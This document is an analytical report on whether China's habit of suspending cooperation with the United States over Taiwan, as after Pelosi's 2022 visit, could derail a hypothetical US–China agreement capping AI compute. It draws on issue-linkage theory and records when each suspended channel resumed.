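# China's suspension of cooperation over Taiwan and the risk to a US–China deal limiting AI compute

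## The question, China's core interests and an example compute deal

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the coast of south-eastern China. The People's Republic of China claims it as a province. The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Taipei since 1979, but it sells the island arms and maintains unofficial ties. Beijing objects to much of this and sometimes responds by suspending cooperation with Washington on other matters. The best-known case came in August 2022, when China cancelled or suspended eight military, law enforcement, counternarcotics and climate channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. A channel is a standing arrangement for two governments to talk or work together, such as a yearly meeting, a working group or a hotline.

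Most of that work had nothing to do with Taiwan, which is why the practice matters for AI. Several research groups have proposed that the United States and China jointly limit the computing power that goes into AI. Such a limit would need inspectors, regular meetings and frequent routine contact between officials. If China took the smaller share of the permitted computing power, it would presumably want something in return, perhaps on trade. Would a crisis over Taiwan interrupt such a deal, and would the interruption do lasting harm? No such deal exists, so any answer must be inferred from China's past conduct, the way verification works and the published proposals.

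### What Beijing means by core interests

"Core interests" is Beijing's term for matters on which it says it will not compromise. The usual starting point is a statement by Dai Bingguo, the state councillor who then oversaw foreign policy, at a US–China dialogue in Washington in July 2009. Dai put the preservation of China's basic system and state security first, sovereignty and territorial integrity second, and the steady development of the economy and society third. In September 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper called *China's Peaceful Development* with a longer list:

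1. state sovereignty;
2. national security;
3. territorial integrity;
4. national reunification;
5. China's constitutional political system and overall social stability;
6. the basic safeguards for sustainable economic and social development.

Chinese leaders now routinely place Taiwan ahead of everything else, although neither list mentions it by name and Dai's ranking puts territory behind the survival of the political system. Xi Jinping told Joe Biden in Bali in November 2022 that Taiwan was at the very core of China's core interests and was the first red line in US–China relations.

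The lists partly explain this. Taiwan falls under sovereignty, territorial integrity and reunification at once, and it has been the only large territory left to reunify since Hong Kong and Macau returned to Chinese rule in the late 1990s. The losing side in the Chinese civil war moved its government to Taipei in 1949, and Beijing considers that war unfinished while the island is ruled separately. The Communist Party has also staked much of its standing at home on reunification, so a leadership that appeared to let Taiwan go might risk losing power. On that reading, Taiwan bears on Dai's first item as well as the second. Beijing also treats American commitments on Taiwan, set out in three joint communiqués between 1972 and 1982, as the condition for normal relations. It can therefore regard suspending other cooperation as a response to a broken condition, while an American official sees an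 unrelated penalty.

The official definitions have two limits. They cover what China will not trade away but not how it will respond when someone offends against those interests, so the link between core interests and suspended channels has to be inferred from China's past actions. They are also loose enough that the sixth item could cover a great many things, including computing power, since China claims a right to development.

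When Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi praised joint work on counternarcotics and on the repatriation of illegal immigrants, both of which China had suspended in 2022, and called for coordination on the safety risks of AI. On Taiwan, Xi urged Washington to "avoid major disruptions to China-U.S. relations", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That warning was about the relationship as a whole, and Xi neither singled out AI as something China would withhold nor exempted it.

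### Compute and the proposals to limit it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses the word for the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs, and divides their use among serving customers, training stronger models and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so an hour of chip time used for one is unavailable to the others. Compute is commonly measured either by counting chips, usually converted into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, or by counting the calculations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A limit on chips restricts what a state is able to do, while a limit on training FLOP restricts what it does with a given model. Below, a compute cap means an agreed ceiling on total compute, and a quota means the share of that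 ceiling each state may hold.

People who want to slow AI down focus on compute largely because inspectors can count it. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a very narrow supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, notes that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, that three firms make the necessary memory, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

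Counting chips still has problems. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a ceiling that was safe in one year may be too high a few years later. Small sites are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance is reliable only for facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculated that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and warned that several such clusters could carry out a large training run together. They give physical inspection a large role because inspectors could start at once, while most of the technical substitutes need years of development.

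Two proposals are detailed enough to serve as reference points. One is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. This limit is severe, since by the paper's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Anyone holding more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The paper concedes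 that the political will for this is missing and that the agreement would give up America's technological lead.

The other is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the two governments strike a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes joint control over the supply of new chips, a search expected to locate 98.5% of existing ones, and audited data centres to which each side sends inspectors. Compute keeps growing throughout. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critical but sympathetic analysis, the United States holds 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China 8%. By 2040 the figures are 35% and 20%, which reduces the American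 advantage from ten to one to less than two to one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* says international compute proposals are at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". It finds that they rely on technical mechanisms, such as metering built into chips, that nobody can yet supply at the standard a treaty would require.

### Why a state might want payment for a smaller quota

Suppose the two sides agreed on a cap and the United States insisted on keeping the larger share of compute. China might accept in return for a side payment, which is something of value that a state receives for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse. How much China would need depends on its surplus, meaning what it gains from the deal minus what it gives up. It would gain American restraint, a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, and the payments themselves, and it would give up whatever it could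 have done with more compute. China has no reason to sign if the surplus is negative, and it has a reason to leave if the surplus becomes negative later.

China's disadvantage would be smaller than the three-to-one ratio suggests, because research speed rises more slowly than compute. In Gan's illustrative model, speed rises with the square root of compute, so a state with three times the research compute would advance about 1.7 times as fast as a rival at the same level of capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave Lawfare a rough guess in August 2026 that tenfold compute means threefold speed, which implies almost the same advantage. Forethought attributes a steeper estimate to the project, fivefold speed for tenfold compute, which would make the advantage about 2.2. None of these figures is a measurement, but they suggest that a quota of one to three would leave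 China permanently slower but still able to compete. A government might conceivably accept a permanent disadvantage of that size in return for something else.

Sources disagree about whether China would demand large concessions in return for a deal. The Astral Codex Ten essay supposes that China is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie, in which case it would want little else in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, questions whether Beijing would see its position that way, and points to China's lead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A Plan A co-author conceded in reply that the case for China's consent weakens considerably if China catches up or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. In any event, a three-to-one ratio is not a tie. It would give China room to grow from the ten-to-one ratio at which Plan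 A starts, but might look like a ceiling on national ambition when compared with what China hopes to have in ten years. Beijing seems more likely to make the second comparison, which is why it is reasonable to assume that China would want concessions.

### The example bargain

This report uses an invented five-part deal as its example. No government has proposed it. Under the deal, the United States and China agree to a verified cap on AI compute that allows China one unit for every three allowed to the United States. In return, China receives licensed American chips, tariff relief and access to American AI models. The ratio and concessions are there to make the argument concrete.

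| Part | What it would do | Nearest published counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Set a ceiling on AI chips in the two countries together, counted in H100-equivalents, with three quarters for the United States and one quarter for China | The shifting national shares that Forethought reports for Plan A |
| Verification | Oblige each side to declare its chips and admit the other's inspectors, who count them and check how the data centres use them | The chip tracking and on-site inspection in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
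| Payments | Let China buy advanced American chips within its quota, lower some American tariffs, and open leading American models to Chinese users under supervision | The older models or economic benefits that China might receive in a scenario by Scher and Thiergart |
| Consultative commission | Bring officials and engineers from both sides together on a fixed schedule to settle disputes over counting and revise the ceiling | The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
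| Incident line | Connect duty officers at any hour about a suspicious finding, an accident or an AI system out of control | Military hotlines |

The licensed chips would count towards China's quota, so they would improve the quality of what China may hold without raising the amount. The chips, tariff relief and model access would all arrive in instalments, so Washington could stop providing them at any time, much as Beijing could stop admitting inspectors.

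The deal includes a commission because a cap needs constant interpretation, such as deciding how many H100s a new Chinese chip is worth or whether a half-finished data centre counts. The critique of Plan A argues that the scenario describes in great detail how each side could destroy the other's data centres but offers almost no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. According to the reply, the structure was deliberately loose and a better one would be welcome. The critique seems more convincing for a deal that has to survive years of bad relations, although a commission would also add another meeting that Beijing could cancel.

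The example differs from the published plans in ways that affect the argument. MIRI's central limit caps the size of a training run equally for everyone, and Plan A moves the two countries closer together, while the example sets an unequal split and includes compensation for it. The example also has inspections in both directions, which some proposals lack. In the Scher and Thiergart scenario, an American company builds a system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work, China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments settle on a "mostly one-directional agreement". Most of the monitoring falls on the United States because China has so few chips. If Beijing suspended cooperation under those terms, it would mainly be withdrawing its own inspectors and losing its ability to monitor American compliance. The example is a harder test because Beijing could shut out American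 inspectors.

In its plain form the bargain contains no clause about Taiwan and no special protection against a crisis.

### The hostage argument

The worry is that Beijing could use such a deal as leverage, or feel obliged to drop it, in a dispute that has nothing to do with chips. Supporters of a deal have recognised this risk too. When Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare why Plan A includes switches that can disable data centres, he imagined a breakdown that begins with "a conflict over Taiwan or something", after which the two sides stop being transparent and start to race.

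The argument applies to crises short of war, since a war over Taiwan would end far more than a compute agreement. It concludes that the example deal would sooner or later fail over Taiwan. That conclusion depends on all five of the argument's premises, which makes it more fragile than it sounds. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

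1. **Taiwan crises will recur.** A cap would have to last for years, and Plan A runs for more than a decade. The premise requires at least one event in that time, such as a visit, an arms sale or a change in American policy, that Beijing treats as a serious breach.

2. **Beijing will answer some of these crises by suspending cooperation.** It need not do so every time. China has other ways to respond, including military exercises and sanctions on companies, and the premise fails if it comes to rely on those instead.

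3. **The suspension will hit a part that the cap needs.** If China called off a round of tariff talks and left the inspectors at work, the cap would carry on. The premise is about the choice of target, and 2022 offers only indirect evidence, because none of the channels that China halted then verified a limit on anything.

4. **The interruption will outlast what the cap can bear.** A gap in inspections is dangerous if it exceeds the response window, the time a state has to act after its rival begins a breakout (a move beyond the quota, openly or in secret) and before the rival's lead becomes decisive. A week's silence and a year's silence are therefore very different things. In Gan's model of a pause, the time a lagging country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than 6 within two years, because compute goes on growing.

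5. **No design prevents this.** The negotiators might separate the inspections from the payments, write in a grace period, or find some way for each side to watch the other without its help. One workable arrangement would be enough to defeat the premise, which makes it the most ambitious claim of the five.

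## Linking issues to reach a deal and linking them to punish

Political scientists use the term "issue linkage" both for the trade at the centre of the example bargain (a smaller quota in return for chips, tariff relief and access to models) and for Beijing's practice of suspending drug or climate cooperation over Taiwan. Both fit the definition in *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980), in which a state makes its actions on one issue depend on how another state behaves on a different one.

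Compensatory linkage joins separate issues in one bargain, so that a side that loses on one issue gains on another. Both governments have to agree to it, and both expect to benefit. Punitive linkage means withholding cooperation on one issue because of a dispute over another. One government can impose it alone, and both usually lose the benefits of the cooperation until it resumes. The same arrangement can serve both purposes. Instalment payments, like those in the example, compensate the recipient, but the payer can also use them to punish by threatening to stop them.

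### How a second issue can make a deal possible

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the highly publicised proposals to link issues in the 1970s seemed to come from countries trying to extend their bargaining or veto power from one area into others. Tollison and Willett were more interested in linkage for mutual benefit. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they argued that it could help governments complete more agreements. Two governments rarely care equally about everything, so each may be willing to give up something it values less for something it values more, even though neither would make its concession for nothing.

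The table applies this to the example bargain, using invented numbers for how much better or worse off each government would consider itself than with no deal.

| Issue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap with a three-to-one split | +6 | −2 |
| Chips, tariff relief and model access for China | −3 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +2 |

Washington would sign a deal containing only the cap, but Beijing would not, and Washington would have no reason to make the payments without the cap. Combining the two leaves both governments better off, with China gaining two points overall. The deal could still work if the payments were smaller or larger. At half their size they would only just cover China's loss from the cap, and at double their size they would use up the whole American gain. Negotiators call the range between those limits the zone of possible agreement.

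In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) examined how negotiators change that zone by adding or subtracting issues. A new issue can create a zone where there was none, as in the table, or widen an existing one. It can also benefit one side at the other's expense, and it can shrink or eliminate the zone. Suppose China also asked for an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, worth five points to Beijing and minus eight to Washington. The full package would then leave the United States five points worse off than no deal, and still two points worse off if China gave up all the payments. Adding the item would therefore prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise have signed, which is a reason to keep Taiwan out of the text, however much Beijing cares about it.

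Real negotiators do not have such a table. Each government has to guess how much the other values what is being traded, and often has trouble working out its own values, because the ministry that would gain from a trade is seldom the one that would have to give something up. Sebenius warned that such organisational problems, transaction costs, unforeseen connections between issues and the amount of information required could change the result. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, also note the added transaction costs, although they describe linkage and direct transfers as probably the most popular strategies for bringing more countries into an agreement. In the American government, a compute deal that included tariff relief would involve trade negotiators, export-control officials and whoever ran the inspections.

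### Tactical and substantive linkage

Barter models start from separate issues that somebody then joins. The political scientist Ernst Haas asked why governments come to see issues as connected. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) distinguished tactical from substantive linkage. In tactical linkage, the issues have no intellectual connection, and a negotiator ties them together to win a point they couldn't win if each issue stood alone. In substantive linkage, the parties have come to share an understanding of how the issues affect one another, and they join them because that knowledge serves a shared goal.

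The example bargain contains both tactical and substantive links. Tariff relief doesn't affect how many chips China may safely hold, so tying it to the quota would be tactical. The sale of licensed American chips is substantively linked to the quota because those chips add to the stock that the inspectors count.

The distinction is easier to define than to apply in an actual negotiation. Haas relied heavily on Robert Rothstein's account of the 1970s talks on stabilising commodity prices. Rothstein considered the linkages in those talks essentially tactical, a way of holding together the Group of 77, a large and varied bloc of developing countries. Haas used the account but did not adopt that judgement. American and Chinese officials disagree in a similar way about Beijing's link between Taiwan and other cooperation. American officials treat the link as tactical, something Beijing could drop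 at will, while Chinese officials treat it as substantive.

### Whether offers of linkage work

For a long time, the claim that linkage helps states reach agreement rested on case studies and a few indirect tests, partly because failed negotiations are easier to overlook than signed treaties. A researcher who looks only at signed treaties may find that many contain trade provisions, but cannot tell whether offering trade made agreement more likely.

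*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) dealt with this by collecting data on failed negotiations for European military alliances and combining them with an existing database of alliance treaties. It then used matching, a statistical method, to compare negotiations in which one side offered trade concessions with otherwise similar ones in which neither did. In negotiations between 1860 and 1945, the offers substantially raised the probability of agreement. Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

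To test whether linkage makes states keep their promises, the dissertation also looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought. Other governments hesitate to ally with these states because they are so likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with other kinds of alliance, and their partners committed fewer opportunistic violations.

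These results give limited support for offering concessions such as tariff relief in a compute deal. Matching can correct only for differences that a researcher has measured. If governments that badly wanted an alliance were also more willing to offer trade, and the data did not capture how much they wanted it, that desire would explain some of the 36 points. Alliance talks also differ greatly from talks on a compute cap. States negotiating an alliance usually expect to be on the same side in a war, while the United States and China would be restraining each other. In a later book, which the international security forum ISSF reviewed in a roundtable, Poast gives more weight to other factors, arguing that alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties' war plans are compatible and tend to fail when the plans clash and the parties have attractive alternatives. If something similar holds for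 compute, tariff relief would matter less than whether Washington and Beijing agree about the danger and how well each thinks it would do without a deal.

### Why a state might punish on a separate issue

The theory of punitive linkage starts from the problem of cheating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better over time by cooperating. A player will keep cooperating as long as the future benefits it would lose by cheating exceed what it would gain now. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) extended this game so that a player who cheated on one issue could be punished on another.

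Linking two issues might help because a strong incentive to cooperate on one can make up for a weak incentive on the other. Suppose cheating on arms control would gain a state 5 points at once and lose it 4 in future cooperation, while cheating on trade would gain it 1 and lose it 6. If the issues are separate, the arms agreement collapses and the trade agreement survives. If cheating on either ends cooperation on both, the state can gain at most 6 and will lose 10, so it keeps both agreements. But linkage can also do damage, because a breakdown on one issue now spreads to the other. Lohmann describes a similar effect between domestic and international politics, where a defection at home may trigger a breakdown abroad.

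Beijing's practice fits the model imperfectly. Players in a prisoner's dilemma know what counts as cheating, but Beijing and Washington disagree about what counts as cheating over Taiwan. The model also works best when the threat is never carried out. Once China suspends functional cooperation (practical joint work on shared problems such as drug trafficking, climate change or avoiding military accidents), both countries lose the benefits. Beijing then gains only if the suspension makes American politicians more cautious later, or if the signal is valuable in itself.

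China can limit its own losses by carefully choosing which cooperation to suspend. Shattuck (2026), in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, argues that Beijing understood in the Biden years that cancelling particular forms of cooperation would hurt the United States more than China.

### American linkage, and two decisions to undo it

American governments have also used linkage. Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, applied it to the Soviet Union. Shattuck quotes Nixon telling Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, that the Soviets should not expect "the benefits of cooperation in one area" while they exploited tension or confrontation elsewhere. The administration let Soviet support for countries such as North Vietnam influence how it negotiated with Moscow on other matters. Nixon threatened to cancel a summit unless the Soviets limited that support.

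Moscow did not always link issues in return. In May 1972, about two weeks before a planned visit to Moscow, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. The Soviet leadership had an obvious reason to cancel the meeting but received him anyway, and the two governments signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms. Nixon and Kissinger also linked issues selectively. They tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports, but resisted pressure to link security and trade over textiles from Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong.

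Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, disagreed with the whole approach. He told the journalist Henry Brandon that every negotiation was a fresh spin of the roulette wheel, with "no necessary connection between the throws". Thompson and Kissinger argued the point in front of Nixon. Thompson's view has some merit as a forecast, since a government that is stubborn about Vietnam may still want an arms treaty, as Moscow did in 1972. It is a weaker argument against linkage as a tactic, because Kissinger did not need the issues to be connected already. Washington could connect them by refusing to move on one until Moscow moved on another. A government that prefers to take each issue separately can do so only if its counterpart agrees.

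In 1993, four years after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, Bill Clinton tried linkage on China. He made its most-favoured-nation status, which gave its goods the ordinary American tariff rates, depend on its observance of human rights. China made no progress on human rights, by Shattuck's account, but in 1994 Clinton kept the status in place and dropped the condition. Revoking it would have raised prices for American importers and exposed American exporters to retaliation, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that Washington would go through with it. The episode suggests how hard it is to make a punitive threat credible when the punishment would also hurt influential people at home.

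Clinton's reversal is an example of delinking, an agreement or habit of continuing to work on one issue whatever happens on others. Shattuck's other example is Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to separate the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty from a wider arms control package. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev had refused to agree to a deal on these missiles without limits on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition early in 1987, and the two leaders signed the treaty that December.

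Shattuck wants Beijing to follow this example by separating Taiwan from nuclear risk reduction and AI. The precedents offer limited encouragement. Clinton and Gorbachev each dropped a link of their own making, apparently because keeping it had come to do them more harm than dropping it would. Neither was conceding anything comparable to Taiwan, and everything in Gorbachev's package concerned arms control. Still, both cases show that a leader can abandon a public condition and survive politically. Beijing might do the same for a compute deal, but probably only if it wanted the deal as much as Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty.

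### The oasis and the desert

Beijing made a well-known statement of its position on linking issues almost a year before the Pelosi visit, during climate talks with the United States. John Kerry, Joe Biden's climate envoy, was in Tianjin on 1 September 2021 when Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, joined by video link. Wang said that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting, states that climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations".

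Wang argued that relations had deteriorated mainly because the United States had made a major strategic miscalculation and treated China as a threat and a rival, so Washington should repair the damage. As first steps, he asked it to stop containing China and to respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom lines" that Beijing had presented to American diplomats that July. The lists named American actions that Beijing wanted stopped and individual cases that concerned it. The bottom lines were that Washington must not undermine China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty and territorial integrity. They closely match the three core interests that Dai Bingguo had set out in 2009. Wang also insisted that cooperation should benefit both countries and not be "one-way traffic".

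The case is stronger when its two arguments are kept separate. The first is a prediction that hostility on trade or Taiwan may weaken cooperation on climate even if nobody decides to end it. To cooperate, officials need permission to meet their counterparts, leaders need some support at home for working with a rival, and each government has to believe that the other will keep its word. Hostility undermines all three. If this is right, the issues have a substantive connection in Haas's sense.

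The other argument is that it is unfair for a government to ask for help only where it needs it while working against its partner everywhere else, because that government gets the benefits of a good relationship without contributing to one. By this argument, China has no reason to cooperate on those terms. Nixon made almost the same complaint about Moscow, so it is awkward for Americans to dismiss this one as peculiarly Chinese.

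The prediction is less persuasive as an explanation of what happened next. According to Asia Society, Kerry visited China three times and held more than 20 virtual meetings with Xie Zhenhua, his Chinese counterpart, in roughly the first year of the Biden administration, despite the bad relationship. The two governments also issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow in November 2021. The talks stopped in August 2022 because Beijing suspended them. The metaphor of spreading sand makes this look like a natural process, but Chinese leaders could have decided differently. Wang's warning was also broader than Taiwan, which the Foreign Ministry's account does not mention. By his reasoning, export controls or a dispute over human rights could do the same damage.

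### The American case for keeping climate separate

Within a week of Biden's inauguration in January 2021, Kerry had set two conditions for working with China on climate, according to the Asia Society. China had to do more to cut emissions within the decade, and the two governments had to treat climate as a "standalone" issue, apart from disputes over human rights, intellectual property or the South China Sea. Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, soon dismissed the second condition.

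American officials thought they could keep climate talks separate from other disputes. According to CNN's *The US and China can't get along*, Jonathan Pershing, Kerry's senior adviser, told Congress in July 2021 that the talks had so far avoided topics such as reports of forced labour in solar panel production, and that the administration could deal with climate and human rights separately. In Tianjin, Kerry argued that climate change was above politics and "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out of global warming*, Reuters). The argument is that emissions do the same damage however badly two governments get on, so a delay caused by another dispute hurts both.

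Haas's earlier research gives this position some support. Ruggie and colleagues (2005), reviewing Haas's career, explain that he thought international organisations solved problems better when their tasks were specific and separable from core questions of national power and status. Climate talks might meet those conditions, but a compute cap is less likely to, because many people in both governments regard AI as a source of national power.

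Alex Wang, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered Stanway a different reason for optimism. Chinese leaders have long said that they act on climate because it benefits China, and if so, bad relations with Washington should not slow them down. This is a good argument about emissions, since China can build solar farms without American help and both countries' domestic policies continue when climate talks are suspended. It does not apply to compute, because China would have little reason to stay within a quarter of the permitted chips unless the United States was also keeping to its limit, and each side would need the other's cooperation to check. Suspending inspections would therefore remove part of what makes the cap acceptable.

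Many in Beijing also doubted that Washington would deliver its side of a climate bargain. CNN reported complaints that the Obama administration had never secured the climate legislation it promised and that Donald Trump had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. Li Shuo of Greenpeace saw a large gap between what the United States preached and what it did. A government that expects its partner to break its promises has another reason to link cooperation to other issues, because it may want a concession on one of them that it can get sooner.

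### A refusal or a price

Wang's statement can also be read as an opening offer. In *Climate crisis*, a *South China Morning Post* column, Shi argued that Beijing saw American climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain between the two powers. Kerry could not negotiate one because his remit covered only climate, and the Biden administration refused to make concessions on other issues in exchange for progress on emissions. Shi thought this left Kerry in an almost impossible position.

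If Shi is right, Beijing was proposing compensatory linkage and Washington was turning it down. But Beijing's demand for an end to "containment" was sweeping and vague. It might have meant anything from lifting a few sanctions to accepting China's position on Taiwan, and Washington could not have known when it had conceded enough. The Foreign Ministry's account partly supports Shi. In it, Wang asks for concrete steps in return for better relations, but the account contains no offer of particular emissions cuts for particular concessions.

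The example bargain would come closer to what Beijing seems to have wanted in 2021, because it offers China concessions on issues Beijing cares about in return for a smaller quota. That would probably make the deal easier to reach than Kerry's standalone cooperation. It would also weaken a familiar American argument, because Washington could hardly insist that compute is separate from the rest of the relationship after trading tariffs and chip sales for compute limits. American negotiators could reply that agreeing to a few named links does not mean accepting every link Beijing might add later. That reply is reasonable, and it would be easier to defend if the agreement listed the accepted links explicitly.

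### Drezner on tactical linkage

By 2026 President Trump was using linkage more freely than Kerry's colleagues had. After a summit in Beijing that May, he described an arms package for Taiwan as a negotiating chip with China. Drezner (2026), in *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*, regards this as typical of Trump's approach to China in both terms. Trump has cared most about economic concessions, mainly Chinese purchases of American goods, and has been willing to give way on human rights or security to get them.

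Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, accepts that linking issues may make sense if a government has leverage across many issues on which another country is vulnerable. He cites Trump's use of security guarantees to extract economic concessions from American allies. China is a less promising target by this standard, because it can link issues too. Shattuck raises the possibility that both governments will do so, with Washington making a trade deal conditional on a more restrained Chinese military posture around Taiwan. Since tariff relief is one of the concessions in the example bargain, an American decision of that kind could interrupt the deal just as a Chinese suspension could.

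Drezner objects to linkage without limits, in which every issue can be traded in a single deal. Most American administrations since the Second World War, with Nixon's as an exception, preferred to bargain over issues separately, each with its own institutions and norms. Drezner thinks they were right to do so where those institutions and norms seemed to work. Compute has none yet, so linkage at the start would not put any at risk and might be the only way to get an agreement. Once inspectors were making regular visits and the consultative commission was settling disputes, using the cap as leverage over tariffs or Taiwan would endanger a working arrangement.

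## What China suspended in August 2022 and when each channel returned

Some of the channels China halted in August 2022 were working arrangements of the kind Drezner wants to protect. Others had almost stopped already, and one may never have started. The harm done by the break therefore depends on how well each channel was working beforehand as well as when it returned.

### The visit and the announcement

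Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and second in line to the presidency, visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022 during a tour of Asia. The last American politician of that rank to visit Taiwan was Newt Gingrich, who went as Speaker in 1997, and Beijing reacted mildly. This time, Shattuck recounts, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned that one mistake did not make the next one legitimate.

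China first responded with two days of live-fire drills around Taiwan. More than 100 warplanes and 10 warships took part, and missiles flew over the island, according to AP's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022). Then, on 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five other kinds of cooperation. Its announcement, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), gave no end date and no terms for resuming the talks or cooperation.

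The Diplomat took "suspension" to imply that the break could be temporary, and regarded the cancelled military talks as the more dangerous step. But the ministry may have intended no difference in severity, and used "cancel" and "suspend" only because people cancel meetings and suspend cooperation. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022) prints the Chinese text beside an English translation. The text lists three cancelled items, a phone call and two meetings, and five suspended items, four of which are continuing forms of cooperation.

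### Beijing's justification and Washington's reply

The ministry said it acted because Pelosi had gone to Taiwan "in disregard of China's strong opposition and serious representations". Beijing also accused Washington of breaking its commitments in the three joint communiqués. Biden's officials had spent months asking for "guardrails" to keep the rivalry from turning into a war, and in July the ministry's spokesman, Zhao Lijian, had replied that the communiqués already were those guardrails.

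The White House summoned China's ambassador, Qin Gang, and called China's conduct irresponsible. White House spokesman John Kirby said the American one-China policy had not changed. AP noted that Pelosi led a separate branch of government and that Biden had no authority to stop her trip. Beijing had already rejected that defence, arguing that Congress is part of the American government and is bound by its commitments.

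Both governments had a point. The law of state responsibility attributes a legislature's acts to the state, but whether a visit breaches the communiqués is a separate question. Biden could not order Pelosi, the Speaker, to stay at home, but she flew on an American military aircraft, which made it harder for Beijing to see the trip as private. The American reply is stronger as an argument about deterrence, because a penalty works best on someone who can avoid the offence, and these penalties fell mainly on the executive's programmes. Shattuck concludes that Beijing made progress in the relationship depend on American support for Taiwan, whether or not the president could control Congress.

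### The eight channels

China's list focused on matters that the Biden administration cared about. Joanna Lewis, a professor at Georgetown University, told E&E News that China was looking for measures "that would actually sting". The table gives the first recorded contact in each channel after the suspension, and how many months after 5 August 2022 it took place. The column on which government valued each channel more is a judgement, since neither published a ranking.

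| Channel | What it did | Who valued it more | First recorded contact | What resumption took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Meant to connect the regional commanders directly | United States | 9 September 2024 (25 months) | Biden–Xi summit, then ten months of waiting |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Planned military exchanges and discussed policy, once a year | United States | 8 January 2024 (17 months) | Summit, then a call between the two top generals |
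| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Reviewed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, once a year | United States, though both gain from avoiding accidents | 3 April 2024 (20 months) | Summit |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Returned Chinese citizens with no right to stay in the United States | United States | 30 March 2024 (20 months) | Summit, then talks between ministers |
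| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Handled requests for evidence and help with individual cases | Mixed, since China also wants fugitives back | No firm date | Unclear |
| Work against transnational crime | Linked police agencies in cases such as people smuggling | Mixed | 18 February 2024 (18 months) | Summit, then talks between ministers |
| Counternarcotics | Shared intelligence on traffickers and discussed controls on chemicals | United States | 30 January 2024 (18 months) | Summit, and the lifting of sanctions on a Chinese police institute |
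| Climate talks | Linked the two envoys and prepared a joint working group | United States | 16 November 2022 (3 months) | Biden–Xi meeting in Bali |

Seven of the eight channels have a usable return date, and the median break among those seven was 18 months. The announcement's wording did not reliably indicate how long a break would last. Cooperation on repatriation, which China "suspended", stopped for longer than the defence policy talks, which it "cancelled".

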